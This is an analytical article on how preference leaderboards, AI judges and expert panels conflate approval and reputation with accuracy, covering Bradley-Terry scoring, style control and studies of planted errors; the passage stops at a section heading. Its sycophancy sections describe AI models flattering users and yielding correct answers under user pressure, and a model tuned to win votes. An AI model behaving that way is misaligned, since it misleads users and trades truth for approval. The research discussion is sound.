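# How Reputation Becomes Measured Competence in AI Evaluation and Expert Judgment

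## Reputation, approval and accuracy

Measures of competence for AI models and human experts often rest on opinion. People vote for the answer they prefer, one AI model grades another's work, or an organiser decides which experts to consult. These opinions are influenced by correctness, but also by length, confidence, neat formatting and a familiar name, and the resulting score combines all these influences in a single number.

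In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) measured how far approval can diverge from accuracy. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve versions, which differed in length and in the errors planted in them, and checked the results by hand. One answer with "major" errors, to a question about coping with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and an invented art called Floga, a mix of flute-playing and yoga. 377 crowd workers compared the answers in pairs and had to wait 20 seconds before each verdict. They gave answers of about 100 words with several major errors a rating of 1025, and correct answers of about 50 words a rating of 970. Compared with a correct answer of full length, halving the length lowered the rating by 121 points, while filling the text with major errors lowered it by only 66. A second group, 20 annotators with master's degrees who judged a sample of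 200 pairings, rated the short correct answers higher, by 1029 to 892.

*Accuracy* is the agreement of an answer, forecast or grade with a truth that anyone can check without first forming an opinion of the author. *Approval* is a judge's favourable response, whatever caused it. *Likability* covers the features of an answer that win approval without making it more accurate, such as polish, padding or flattery. *Reputation* is what people or models already believe about the competence of a person, a model, an institution or a source. The crowd workers did not know which version they were reading, so their verdicts were due to likability and not to reputation.

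### Three measures built on judgment

The best-known leaderboard based on user votes is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Anyone can vote, though Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. A visitor types any prompt, reads the answers of two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names in view do not count towards the ranking. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, point out that a blind voter cannot judge a model by its reputation. However, a regular visitor who recognises a model's writing style could still be influenced by its reputation. The site uses the votes to give each model a single score. A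 model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed, according to Arena's listing policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

A model judge is an AI model that compares answers in place of a human voter. It receives the user's prompt, two answers labelled A and B, and instructions. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reprints one set of instructions, under which the judge must write its own answer, then compare both candidates with it and correct their mistakes, and then weigh how helpful, relevant and concise they are. The judge returns a label such as "Assistant A is significantly better", and software turns the labels into numbers. In the test described on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, GPT-4 compares each model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the same opponent, always an early version of GPT-4. Each model gets a score between 0 and 1, and OpenAI's o1-mini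 leads that table of 72 models with 0.79.

Writing an answer first helps only if the judge can answer the question correctly. Otherwise, it grades other answers against its own mistakes. A judge that spots an error may also fail to penalise it. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor errors at 1206 and short correct ones at 1096, and it sometimes preferred a long answer with major errors even after detecting them.

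An expert panel involves two kinds of judgment. The organiser decides whom to ask and how much weight to give each answer, and the experts judge the question itself, usually with some background evidence. Each expert gives a probability or a range, and the organiser combines these into one estimate. Suppose three engineers put the chance that a dam will fail at 10, 20 and 60%. With equal weights, the panel's estimate is 30%. If the third engineer gets half the total weight and the other two get a quarter each, the estimate rises to 37.5% without any new evidence about the dam. The organiser might base the larger weight on how often other researchers cite the engineer (a citation weight) or on the engineer's results on questions with known answers (a performance weight), the only one of the two based on a direct test of accuracy.

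### From votes to scores

Turning votes into a ranking takes a statistical model, because models do not all meet each other equally often and a win over a strong opponent should count for more than a win over a weak one. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons. It gives every competitor one strength number. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

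P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

or, rearranged,

ln [ P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ] = a − b.

The difference between two scores is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that one model beats the other. If a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, its odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and the scores differ by ln(1.5), or about 0.405. Leaderboards usually use a scale borrowed from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, the same gap is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. The 55-point lead of the long, wrong answers in Wu and Aji's experiment corresponds to winning about 58% of the time.

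Predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 100 points to every model changes nothing, and the scale has to be set at an arbitrary point. A computer finds the scores by searching for the set that makes the whole record of votes most probable. The site first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits players who improve, but a model with fixed weights stays the same. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that ran the site, gives this as a reason for switching to Bradley-Terry, under which the order of the votes makes no difference. The group counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

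Rating each model with a single number is a strong assumption. If A beats B at odds of 1.5 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, the rating formula predicts that A beats C at 3 to 1, even if no one has compared A with C. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions on 1.8 million Arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. That is a lead of about 105 points instead of the implied 73. Voters prefer the stronger of two closely related models more often than the formula predicts, perhaps because the models' answers differ in only a few details. The correction that Bakshi and colleagues propose barely changes the leaderboard order, so the error matters mainly to developers who want to know how much a new version improves on the old one.

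A deeper limit is that the formula has no term for truth. A vote from someone who checked the facts counts the same as one from someone who liked the bullet points. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, illustrates the problem with one model that gives correct but terse replies and another that is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery ones. Their partial remedy, style control, estimates model scores with measured features of style held equal.

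Votes track accuracy to some extent. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to rejudge a sample of Arena's pairings blind, with a search engine and three to five minutes for each. The students agreed with the original voters in 73 to 83% of cases, and with each other in 79 to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute the lower agreement with voters mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. But the test paired GPT-4-Turbo with two clearly weaker models, so even a careless reader would often pick the right one. Likability can influence votes more when models are closely matched, as they are at the top of a leaderboard.

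The scores also don't measure whether either answer was good. Chen and colleagues followed votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. The rise in "both are bad" verdicts persisted after controlling for the prompts and appeared within the same voters over time, which suggests that voters' standards rose. Approval of the models fell, but higher standards would not be expected to change their relative scores.

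### When approval is the right target

For some tasks, none of this is a defect. A wedding toast is meant to please its listeners, so if a judge enjoys one toast more than another, that is evidence that it is better. On a conference poster, also titled *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". *Search Arena* (2025), a study of AI models that search the web, treats the winning answer as the one closer to the user's preferences, and explicitly not as the correct one.

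Much of what people ask AI has no checkable answer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a fact-check of 50 conversations, most of which dealt with recommendations, feelings, or general questions about politics and morals. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the option with the most mistakes.

Problems arise when a single number covers both kinds of task. Surge AI, which sells human ratings and so has a competing product to promote, published an Arena vote for an answer that equated a 9-inch round cake pan with a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. Their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches. That vote counts as much in an overall ranking as a vote on a toast. Asking raters for a single overall score does not solve this either. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) related such scores to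 the errors raters had marked and found that refusals to answer lowered the score most and factual errors far less. An answer can therefore receive a high overall score despite containing many false statements.

### Reputation as evidence

Unlike likability, reputation deserves some weight in a judgment about accuracy. A doctor whose diagnoses have usually been right is more likely than an unknown doctor to be right about the next patient. Reputation sets the starting odds that an answer is right, and new evidence multiplies those odds. The multiplier is the probability of seeing that evidence if the answer is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is wrong.

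Suppose an author's reputation puts the odds that an answer is correct at 2 to 1. A grader applies a test that correct answers pass three times as often as wrong ones, and the answer passes. If the test result depends only on the answer, the odds become 2 × 3, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of about 86%.

Now suppose the grader recognises the author and reads the doubtful passages generously, so that a pass looks twice as strong as it is, with an apparent multiplier of 6 instead of 3. A reader who also knows the author starts from odds of 2 to 1, treats the grade as an independent test, and arrives at 12 to 1, or about 92%. The reader has unknowingly counted reputation twice, once in the starting odds and again through the grade. If the starting odds were sound, one in 7 such answers is wrong, while the reader expects one in 13.

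Adding more graders does not correct this error if they all know who the author is. Three independent passes would raise the odds to 2 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 54 to 1. If each grader's knowledge of the author doubled the multiplier to 6, three passes would raise them to 432 to 1. For an obscure author, the error lowers the odds and can reverse the verdict. Starting odds of 1 to 2 and an honest multiplier of 3 give 3 to 2 in favour of the answer. If the grader's doubts about the author halve the multiplier, the odds are only 3 to 4, and the reader rejects an answer that the evidence supports.

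The error is counting reputation twice, so a grader who takes it into account has not necessarily done anything wrong. The grader may report a final judgment of 6 to 1 that includes reputation, as long as the reader knows this and does not multiply by reputation again. Or the grader can report the test result alone, which is easiest to do honestly when the author's name is hidden (blinding).

Likability by definition carries no information about accuracy, so its proper multiplier is 1 and counting it even once is a mistake. Deciding which features are merely likable is harder. Length can be padding, but it can also come with worked-out reasoning that makes an answer better, as Li and colleagues concede about their own adjustment.

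### Leaks and feedback loops

A *leak* is the entry of reputation or likability into a score meant to measure accuracy. It may affect only one score, as when a grader gives a well-known author a few extra marks and nobody consults the result again. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the underlying habit in 1920. Raters who thought well of a person in general let that opinion influence their ratings of the person's separate qualities, a tendency now known as the halo effect. It works in the negative direction too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, raters saw some answers that belonged to a different question, and the results suggest that raters who have decided an answer is bad may then assume it contains more errors.

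A *feedback loop* is a leak that recurs because each score raises the reputation or likability that influences the next one. The classic account comes from the sociology of science. In 1968 Robert Merton, with Harriet Zuckerman, described how already eminent scientists tend to gain further recognition, and called this the "Matthew effect" after a passage in the Gospel of Matthew. Unlike in a single leak, the error can grow without any judge becoming more biased. For example, an organiser who invites an expert because of past invitations adds another invitation to the record that the next organiser will read.

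Blind voting prevents names from influencing votes, but developers can still see which kinds of answers win and train for them. LMArena, as Arena called itself for a time, told its users that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained". In 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that LMArena described as customised to optimise for human preference. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* that this version's replies were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. A developer can train on one round of votes and enter a more likable model in the next, whether or not that model is right more often.

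## What voters reward on preference leaderboards

### From prompt to score

A visitor to Arena asks for help with an email to a landlord about a broken boiler, and two unnamed models each write a draft. The visitor can send follow-up prompts to the same pair before voting. After the vote, the site picks a new pair for the next answer, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*.

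The vote then has to pass several filters. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* mentions one for answers that reveal a model's identity and another, added in September 2025, for users whose voting patterns suggest they choose arbitrarily. These filters don't test whether the winning answer is true.

Votes that pass go into the Bradley-Terry fit. Suppose the two drafts came from Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 4.7 (High), which scored 1,527 and 1,501 on 22 November 2026. The formula gives Gemini a 53.7% chance of winning. A win pulls Gemini's score up with a force of 1 − 0.537 = 0.463. A loss is more surprising, so it pulls the score down with a greater force, 0.537. The fit finds the scores at which these pulls cancel out for every model, so that each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. One vote changes the score of a model with 60,000 votes by only about 0.006 points, but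 a taste that many voters share can change it by far more.

Voters don't see the models' names, so fame has little direct effect on their votes, but Arena has found an indirect one. In March 2026 the site began to turn 10% of its direct chats, in which users talk to a model they have picked by name, into anonymous battles between two random models. These votes have counted since May. Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena gives no cause for the second bias. People who pick a company's model by name may like the style its models share, or a model may continue more smoothly from text written by another model from the same company. In both cases, the user's initial choice of a named model affects the anonymous vote. Arena now estimates both biases in its regression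 and removes them from the scores.

### How little separates the leaders

The text leaderboard of 22 November, published by Arena (2026), ranks 427 models on 9.2 million votes. The first model has 1,527 points, the second 1,520 and the tenth 1,501. In early September the top ten were even closer, from 1,507 down to 1,492, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of the rankings. The rating formula converts these gaps into votes:

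| Gap between two models | Higher model's share of votes | Votes per 1,000 that must switch to turn a tie into this gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points (first and second, November) | 51.0% | 10 |
| 15 points (first and tenth, September) | 52.2% | 22 |
| 26 points (first and tenth, November) | 53.7% | 37 |

In September, a likable habit that changed one vote in 45 would therefore have been enough to move a model from tenth place to first.

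Collecting more votes makes a ranking more precise, but it does not correct a bias that most voters share. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 had 2,906 votes and a margin of error of 11 points either way, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 76,015 votes and a margin of 3. The margin shrinks because random errors cancel out as votes accumulate. If most voters like longer or friendlier answers, their errors all point the same way and do not cancel out.

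### Errors that readers miss

Wu and Aji's experiment with planted errors shows how strong such shared habits can be. They started from a standard set of 80 questions and dropped those on mathematics, coding and estimation, which need expertise, and those on creative writing and role-play, which are matters of taste. Each of the 40 remaining questions had six kinds of answer, each in a long and a short version. They paired each of these twelve versions with every other in both left-right orders, giving 12 × 11 × 40 = 5,280 comparisons. The crowd workers were Americans with at least a 99% success rate on more than 5,000 earlier tasks, and none judged more than 20 pairs. The table gives the resulting ratings, with the long version before the slash and the short one after. All versions started at 1000.

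| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 / 970 | 1162 / 1029 | 1482 / 1096 | 1320 / 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 / 1002 | 1137 / 964 | 1415 / 988 | 1265 / 997 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 / 952 | 1024 / 873 | 1206 / 851 | 1182 / 891 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 / 937 | 892 / 832 | 861 / 710 | 979 / 782 |
| Correct facts, spelling errors | 1041 / 941 | 1138 / 986 | 1213 / 824 | 1126 / 841 |
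| Correct facts, bad grammar | 1015 / 921 | 1108 / 855 | 771 / 582 | 904 / 662 |

Crowd workers rated every long version above every short one. The lowest-rated long answers, which had bad grammar, scored 1015, and the highest-rated short ones scored 1002. Among answers of the same length, the crowd rated correct ones above those with several errors, but by less. The two AI judges penalized factual errors far more, yet both rated long answers with correct facts and bad grammar below long answers with major factual errors. The experts rated the factually correct answers 216 points higher.

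The experts' figures are rough, since 200 comparisons leave only about 33 for each version. Crowd workers and experts also agreed on individual pairs barely more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa between GPT-4 and Claude-1 was 0.51.

Crowd workers mostly failed to find the errors, so their overall verdicts did not just reflect a preference for detail over accuracy. Wu and Aji tested this by asking for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. For accuracy, the crowd workers rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with major errors at 955. Separating the criteria helped GPT-4, which rated short correct answers at 1158 for accuracy and long answers with several minor errors at 993, the reverse of its overall ranking.

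Confident wording makes errors harder to find. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had several 2023 models summarise news, describe products and write how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and unsure. Crowd workers marked factual errors, with instructions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, and the three researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The researchers found errors in 24.6% of the assertive answers, about twice the 12.5% they found in the cautious ones. The crowd marked errors in only 2.2% of the assertive answers, less than a third of the 7.1% they marked in the cautious ones.

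The researchers' sample was small, about 60 answers for each style of wording, and they concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for error. But length doesn't explain why readers missed more of the errors in the assertive text. Separate raters' scores for assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. That could mean that confidence wins approval or that good answers sound confident, and the experiment can't separate the two.

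### Agreement and flattery

Agreement with the user is harder to measure from a response's text alone than length or confidence because, unlike them, it depends on who is asking. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for AI models' tendency to agree with users or flatter them.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to sycophantic AI in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 people read about a personal conflict taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Each then read one AI answer that sided with either the narrator or the forum. Those whose answer sided with the narrator rated its quality 9% higher. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds, and the sycophantic version again got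 ratings 9% higher. The people who used that version also came away surer that they had been right and less willing to make amends. These ratings show that users prefer answers that side with them, but they don't measure how much this reduces accuracy, because a forum's verdict is not a checkable truth.

Each participant in those experiments saw only one kind of answer. An Arena voter sees two, and flattery might be easier to notice beside a plainer reply. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations about personal matters with three unlabelled AIs, one flattering, one neutral and one that challenged their views. All three had the same instructions on tone and formatting. When asked which AI they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with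 33.3% expected by chance. Those who did tended to say it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

A three-way choice gives only a lower limit on the lead in leaderboard points. If the people who preferred the flattering AI to both rivals would also prefer it to either one alone, it would win at least 54.6% of a two-way vote. That equals a lead of 32 leaderboard points, more than the current gap between first and tenth place on Arena. The figure applies only to personal conversations, and only to a choice between a model instructed to agree and one instructed not to. Competing commercial models probably differ much less.

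The preference also doesn't seem to come from better information. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 391 people, users rated the flattering AI higher for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but not detectably higher for practical advice and new perspectives. Over three weeks of regular conversations, people continued to find the flattering AI more helpful than the neutral one.

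Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, added a measure of accuracy. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. They told an "objective" persona to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave a baseline no special instructions. All four got 53 to 54% of the questions right on a general knowledge test. But when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, final accuracy was 81.9% for the objective persona, 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic persona and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

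Then 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, each with one of the personas. The objective persona, the most accurate under pressure, was the least popular. On five-point scales, people rated it 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. But the two sycophantic personas did no better than the baseline.

This comparison differs from the one in the three-way test, where a majority preferred flattery, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The neutral AI in that test was instructed neither to agree nor to disagree, whereas an ordinary model already agrees a good deal. Naveed and Fain's baseline took the user's side 71.7% of the time on one set of opinion questions. Both results are consistent with people rewarding agreement up to about the level of current models, but little beyond it. The main effect on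 a leaderboard would then be to penalize developers who make a model less agreeable.

The size and cause of that penalty are still unclear. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in policy discussions, so participants never chose between a true answer and a pleasant false one. Their instructions also changed both the model's tone and how readily it disagreed. If tone is the cause, a developer could keep the accuracy and regain the approval by making the model more polite.

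### Whose approval the number records

A leaderboard combines everyone's votes, which can hide large differences between groups of voters. If programmers cast 60% of the votes and prefer model A to model B 70% of the time, while everyone else prefers B 70% of the time, A gets 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the votes. A leads by only 8 points, although each group has a strong preference. If the programmers' share fell to 40%, B would lead by 8 points without any change in either model or in anyone's taste.

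On 22 November, Arena (2026) counted 3.1 million votes on prompts about software and IT services, a third of all text votes. Gemini 4 Carbon leads that category by 1 point and the overall list by 7. The mix of prompts also changes. In May, Arena began to count votes from converted direct chats. These votes lean towards coding, longer queries and harder prompts, and Arena told users to expect scores to shift slightly as it added them. Its Expert leaderboard uses only the most demanding prompts, which made up 5.5% of the total when the leaderboard opened in November 2025.

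In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) compared individual users' rankings of models with the overall ranking. From a 2023 release of Arena data with 13,383 users, they took the 115 who had cast at least 25 votes and computed a ranking for each. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With Bradley-Terry scores, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of the 115 users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single global leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

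That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The average user in the sample had submitted 59 queries. With 20 models and two per query, each model appeared in about six of that user's battles. A model that a user would prefer in 60% of battles over the long run has only a 54% chance of winning more than half of six. Personal rankings built on so few votes would differ widely even if all 115 people had identical tastes.

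The average correlation also depends on the formula, rising to 0.43 when Gârbacea and colleagues used Elo ratings instead of Bradley-Terry on the same votes. They suggest that Elo smooths out real differences between people. A simpler explanation is that Bradley-Terry is unreliable on small samples. If a model has won all of its few battles, its best-fitting Bradley-Terry score is infinite, while an Elo rating starts at 1000 and moves by at most 32 points per vote. The study tested its correlations against zero. A fairer benchmark would be to draw 59 votes at random from the whole pool, as if they came from one average user, and measure how well the resulting ranking matches the overall one.

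Some evidence suggests that users' tastes really do differ. A model that Gârbacea and colleagues trained on each user's topics and writing style predicted personal Elo ratings with 35% less error than a guess based on the average user, and Bradley-Terry scores with 12% less. But they tested it on only 18 users and chose its settings based on how well it did on those same users, which tends to inflate such gains. People probably differ in which models they prefer, as they do in what they ask, but the size of that difference in preference is still unknown.

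### The case for voting

Arena's defence is that the best evaluations reflect "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion". The argument has some force, because the questions on a fixed test can end up in a model's training data, after which a high score may reflect memorisation. Developers can't train on the exact question a visitor will type tomorrow, though they can still learn what kind of answer tends to win. Visitors also bring tasks that no test designer would think of, and they have a reason to care about the answer.

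Arena users also know what they wanted. A tenant who asks for an email about a broken boiler, for example, knows best whether the draft is too sharp for their landlord. Arena has applied this principle to its video rankings. Other members of its Discord community could once vote on the results of someone's prompt, but since March 2026 only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. Wu and Aji's crowd workers judged answers to questions they hadn't asked, and may have read the answers less carefully than an Arena user would.

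People who write a prompt know what they wanted, but they may not know which answer is true. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually asks because they don't know. They have little advantage over a crowd worker in judging the answer, and may go by its length, confidence or agreement with them instead. The defence is strongest for tasks like the email, where the user's approval is close to what the evaluation should measure.

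Tasks whose results a voter can try out fall between these cases. In the week in September when 15 points separated the top ten text models, 172 points separated the top ten on Arena's web development leaderboard, according to IT之家. The first model there, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, would beat the tenth in 73% of votes. It joined the text leaderboard a few days later and was not in the top fifteen there in November. The web development gap may be wider because a voter can find a broken button on a web page by clicking it, while a false date in a fluent paragraph looks just like a true one. Models may also differ more at building websites than at conversation.

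## Adjusting leaderboard scores for style

The operators of a leaderboard can't check every answer, but they can measure each one's length and formatting. Style control uses these measurements to estimate what the scores would be if both answers in every battle had the same length and formatting. Li and colleagues introduced it in LMSYS's August 2024 blog post *Does style matter?* to explain why GPT-4o mini ranked higher, and the Claude models lower, than anecdotal experience suggested they should.

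### From style to score

The adjustment starts with the usual record of each battle, which lists the two models, their positions on the screen and the winner. A program then counts the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), headers, bold passages and lists in each answer.

For each feature, the program divides the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. If one answer has 520 tokens and the other 500, the result is 20/1,020, or about 0.02. If they have 40 and 20 tokens, the result is 20/60, or about 0.33, because 20 extra tokens make much more difference to a short answer. The program then rescales the results so that the features' effects can be compared.

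The four rescaled differences, z₁ to z₄, enter the Bradley-Terry formula as extra terms:

ln [ P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ] = a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

The model coefficients, a and b, are the leaderboard scores. The style coefficients, g₁ to g₄, give the change in log-odds for each extra unit of length or formatting. The regression fits both sets of coefficients to the votes at the same time. When two answers match in all four features, the style terms are zero and the log-odds equal a − b. The adjusted scores therefore predict votes between answers of equal length and formatting.

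Li and colleagues ran the regression with different sets of features and got these style coefficients:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If length is measured in standard deviations, as it usually is, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's wins about 56% of votes. That advantage equals 43 leaderboard points, compared with about 5 for one standard deviation more lists.

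The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length. Longer answers probably contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then includes some of the effect of length. The coefficient for length could likewise include the effect of something that none of the four features measures, such as a fuller explanation.

In an invented example, model B beats model A in 60% of votes, a log-odds lead of 0.405, or 70 points. B's answers are 1.2 units longer than A's in every battle, and the two models format their answers alike. With the coefficient of 0.249, length accounts for 0.249 × 1.2, or about 0.30, of B's lead. This leaves a difference of 0.105 between the adjusted scores, so B's lead shrinks from 70 points to about 18. The formula predicts that B would win about 52.6% of votes between answers of equal length.

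### The new rankings of August 2024

After the adjustment, ChatGPT-4o was still first on the 2024 leaderboard, and two experimental versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro were still tied for second. But the adjustment separated five models that had been tied for sixth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to fourth, Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth, an experimental Gemini 1.5 Flash fell to ninth, GPT-4o mini fell to eleventh, and Grok-2 mini fell to eighteenth.

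When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on hard prompts alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

A model's adjusted rank depends on which style features the analyst includes. Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to fourteenth when the adjustment covered only length, to eighth when it covered only formatting, and to tenth when it covered both. None of these ranks is obviously the correct one, because nobody checked whether the answers were right. The changes show that style was correlated with winning, but not whether Grok-2 mini had been padding its answers or explaining them well.

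Style control has been Arena's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a study that rates models with the same method. The November 2026 scores in the previous section, including the 26-point gap between first and tenth place, are therefore presumably already adjusted for style.

Outsiders can check much of this work. In July 2025, LMArena released 140,000 battles with their token and formatting counts, and reported that the style coefficients had been fairly stable over time (LMArena, 2025). That December, it published the code behind its leaderboards, including the extension for style control. As of April 2026, Arena published four of its rankings (text, image input, web search and documents) both with and without the adjustment.

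The search ranking became an exception to the default in August 2025. Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently, and went back to showing plain Bradley-Terry scores while it studied why. A style coefficient describes how voters reacted in one setting and may not apply in another.

### Tone and waiting time

Length and formatting don't cover everything voters might like. In 2025, when recent models seemed more emotionally expressive, Arena added emojis and tone to the regression and called the result sentiment control. To measure tone, Arena used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to give the chatbot's replies in each conversation one of five labels, from "very negative" to "very positive", with instructions to ignore the user's messages.

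Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick customised for human preference dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which had a plainer style, rose. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 100 points. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except "negative". Even very negative replies beat them 54% of the time, which Arena says is probably because users sometimes ask a chatbot to insult them and enjoy the result.

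These win rates compare tones without accounting for which models wrote the answers. If the stronger models of early 2025 were also more cheerful, part of the 100 points comes from their strength. The regression is meant to separate tone from strength, but Arena warned that cheerful answers might also be better for reasons it hadn't measured. Arena planned to extend sentiment control to all categories, but the rankings it released in April 2026 come with and without style control and have no separate set for sentiment.

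Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for a different extra feature, the time an answer takes to load. Its votes come from users of Scale's own chat application, which occasionally offers them two answers to their latest message, one from the model they have been using and one from another model, without showing which is which. Users can decline before seeing either answer. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of these comparisons, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

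The regression controls for differences in length, formatting and loading time, and for any advantage held by the model already in the conversation. The table shows how each adjustment changed the ranks of six of the 13 models.

| Model | No style control | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
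| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Here the adjustment did change first place. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose answers tended to be long, lost it to GPT-5 Chat.

Adjusting for formatting is well justified for OpenAI's o3. The version Scale used often returned plain text without the markup that the application turns into headings and bullet points. Readers therefore saw a worse layout for reasons that had little to do with o3's ability. Adjusting for layout alone moved o3 from ninth to fifth.

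Treating loading time as a matter of style is harder to justify. Users preferred slower answers, and Scale AI suggests that they may subconsciously take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But some models are slow because they work through a problem before answering, and on difficult prompts the thinking versions of the Claude models beat the ordinary versions. Adjusting for loading time alone drops the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh, and this may remove some of the real benefit of thinking. Scale concedes that unmeasured factors could explain the preference for slow answers.

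Scale has also promised not to give outsiders the votes behind its ranking. This keeps developers from training on them, but it also keeps anyone outside the company from rerunning the regression with loading time left out.

### Removing quality along with style

Length poses the same problem as loading time. When a model writes out its reasoning, a voter may prefer its answer because of the reasoning, but the regression shows only that the longer answer won.

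In the invented example, suppose that 0.20 of the 0.30 attributed to length comes from worked steps that make B's answers better. B's lead should then be 0.105 + 0.20 = 0.305, or 53 points. The adjusted lead of 18 points is further from this figure than the unadjusted lead of 70.

Wu and Aji's experiment shows that length can win votes without adding substance. But extra length may also add substance, and a regression on votes can't separate the two effects. Equal length isn't a well-defined condition either, because an editor could halve a long answer by cutting its repetitions or its reasoning, with very different effects on its quality.

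Unmeasured features cause the opposite error, because their effect stays in the model scores. If a confident tone accounts for 0.08 of B's remaining 0.105, B's lead on substance is only 0.025, or about 4 points. Sentiment control wouldn't catch this. It defines a neutral tone as calm, factual and straightforward, so it could give a calm, confident falsehood the same label as a calm, cautious truth.

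These adjustments also do not account for agreement with the user, which most people preferred in the three-way test by Ibrahim and colleagues. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French voting site Compar:IA, describes the adjusted coefficient as the preference that remains after the regression accounts for the measured features of presentation. It warns against treating the coefficient as "pure skill".

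### Models that always write the same way

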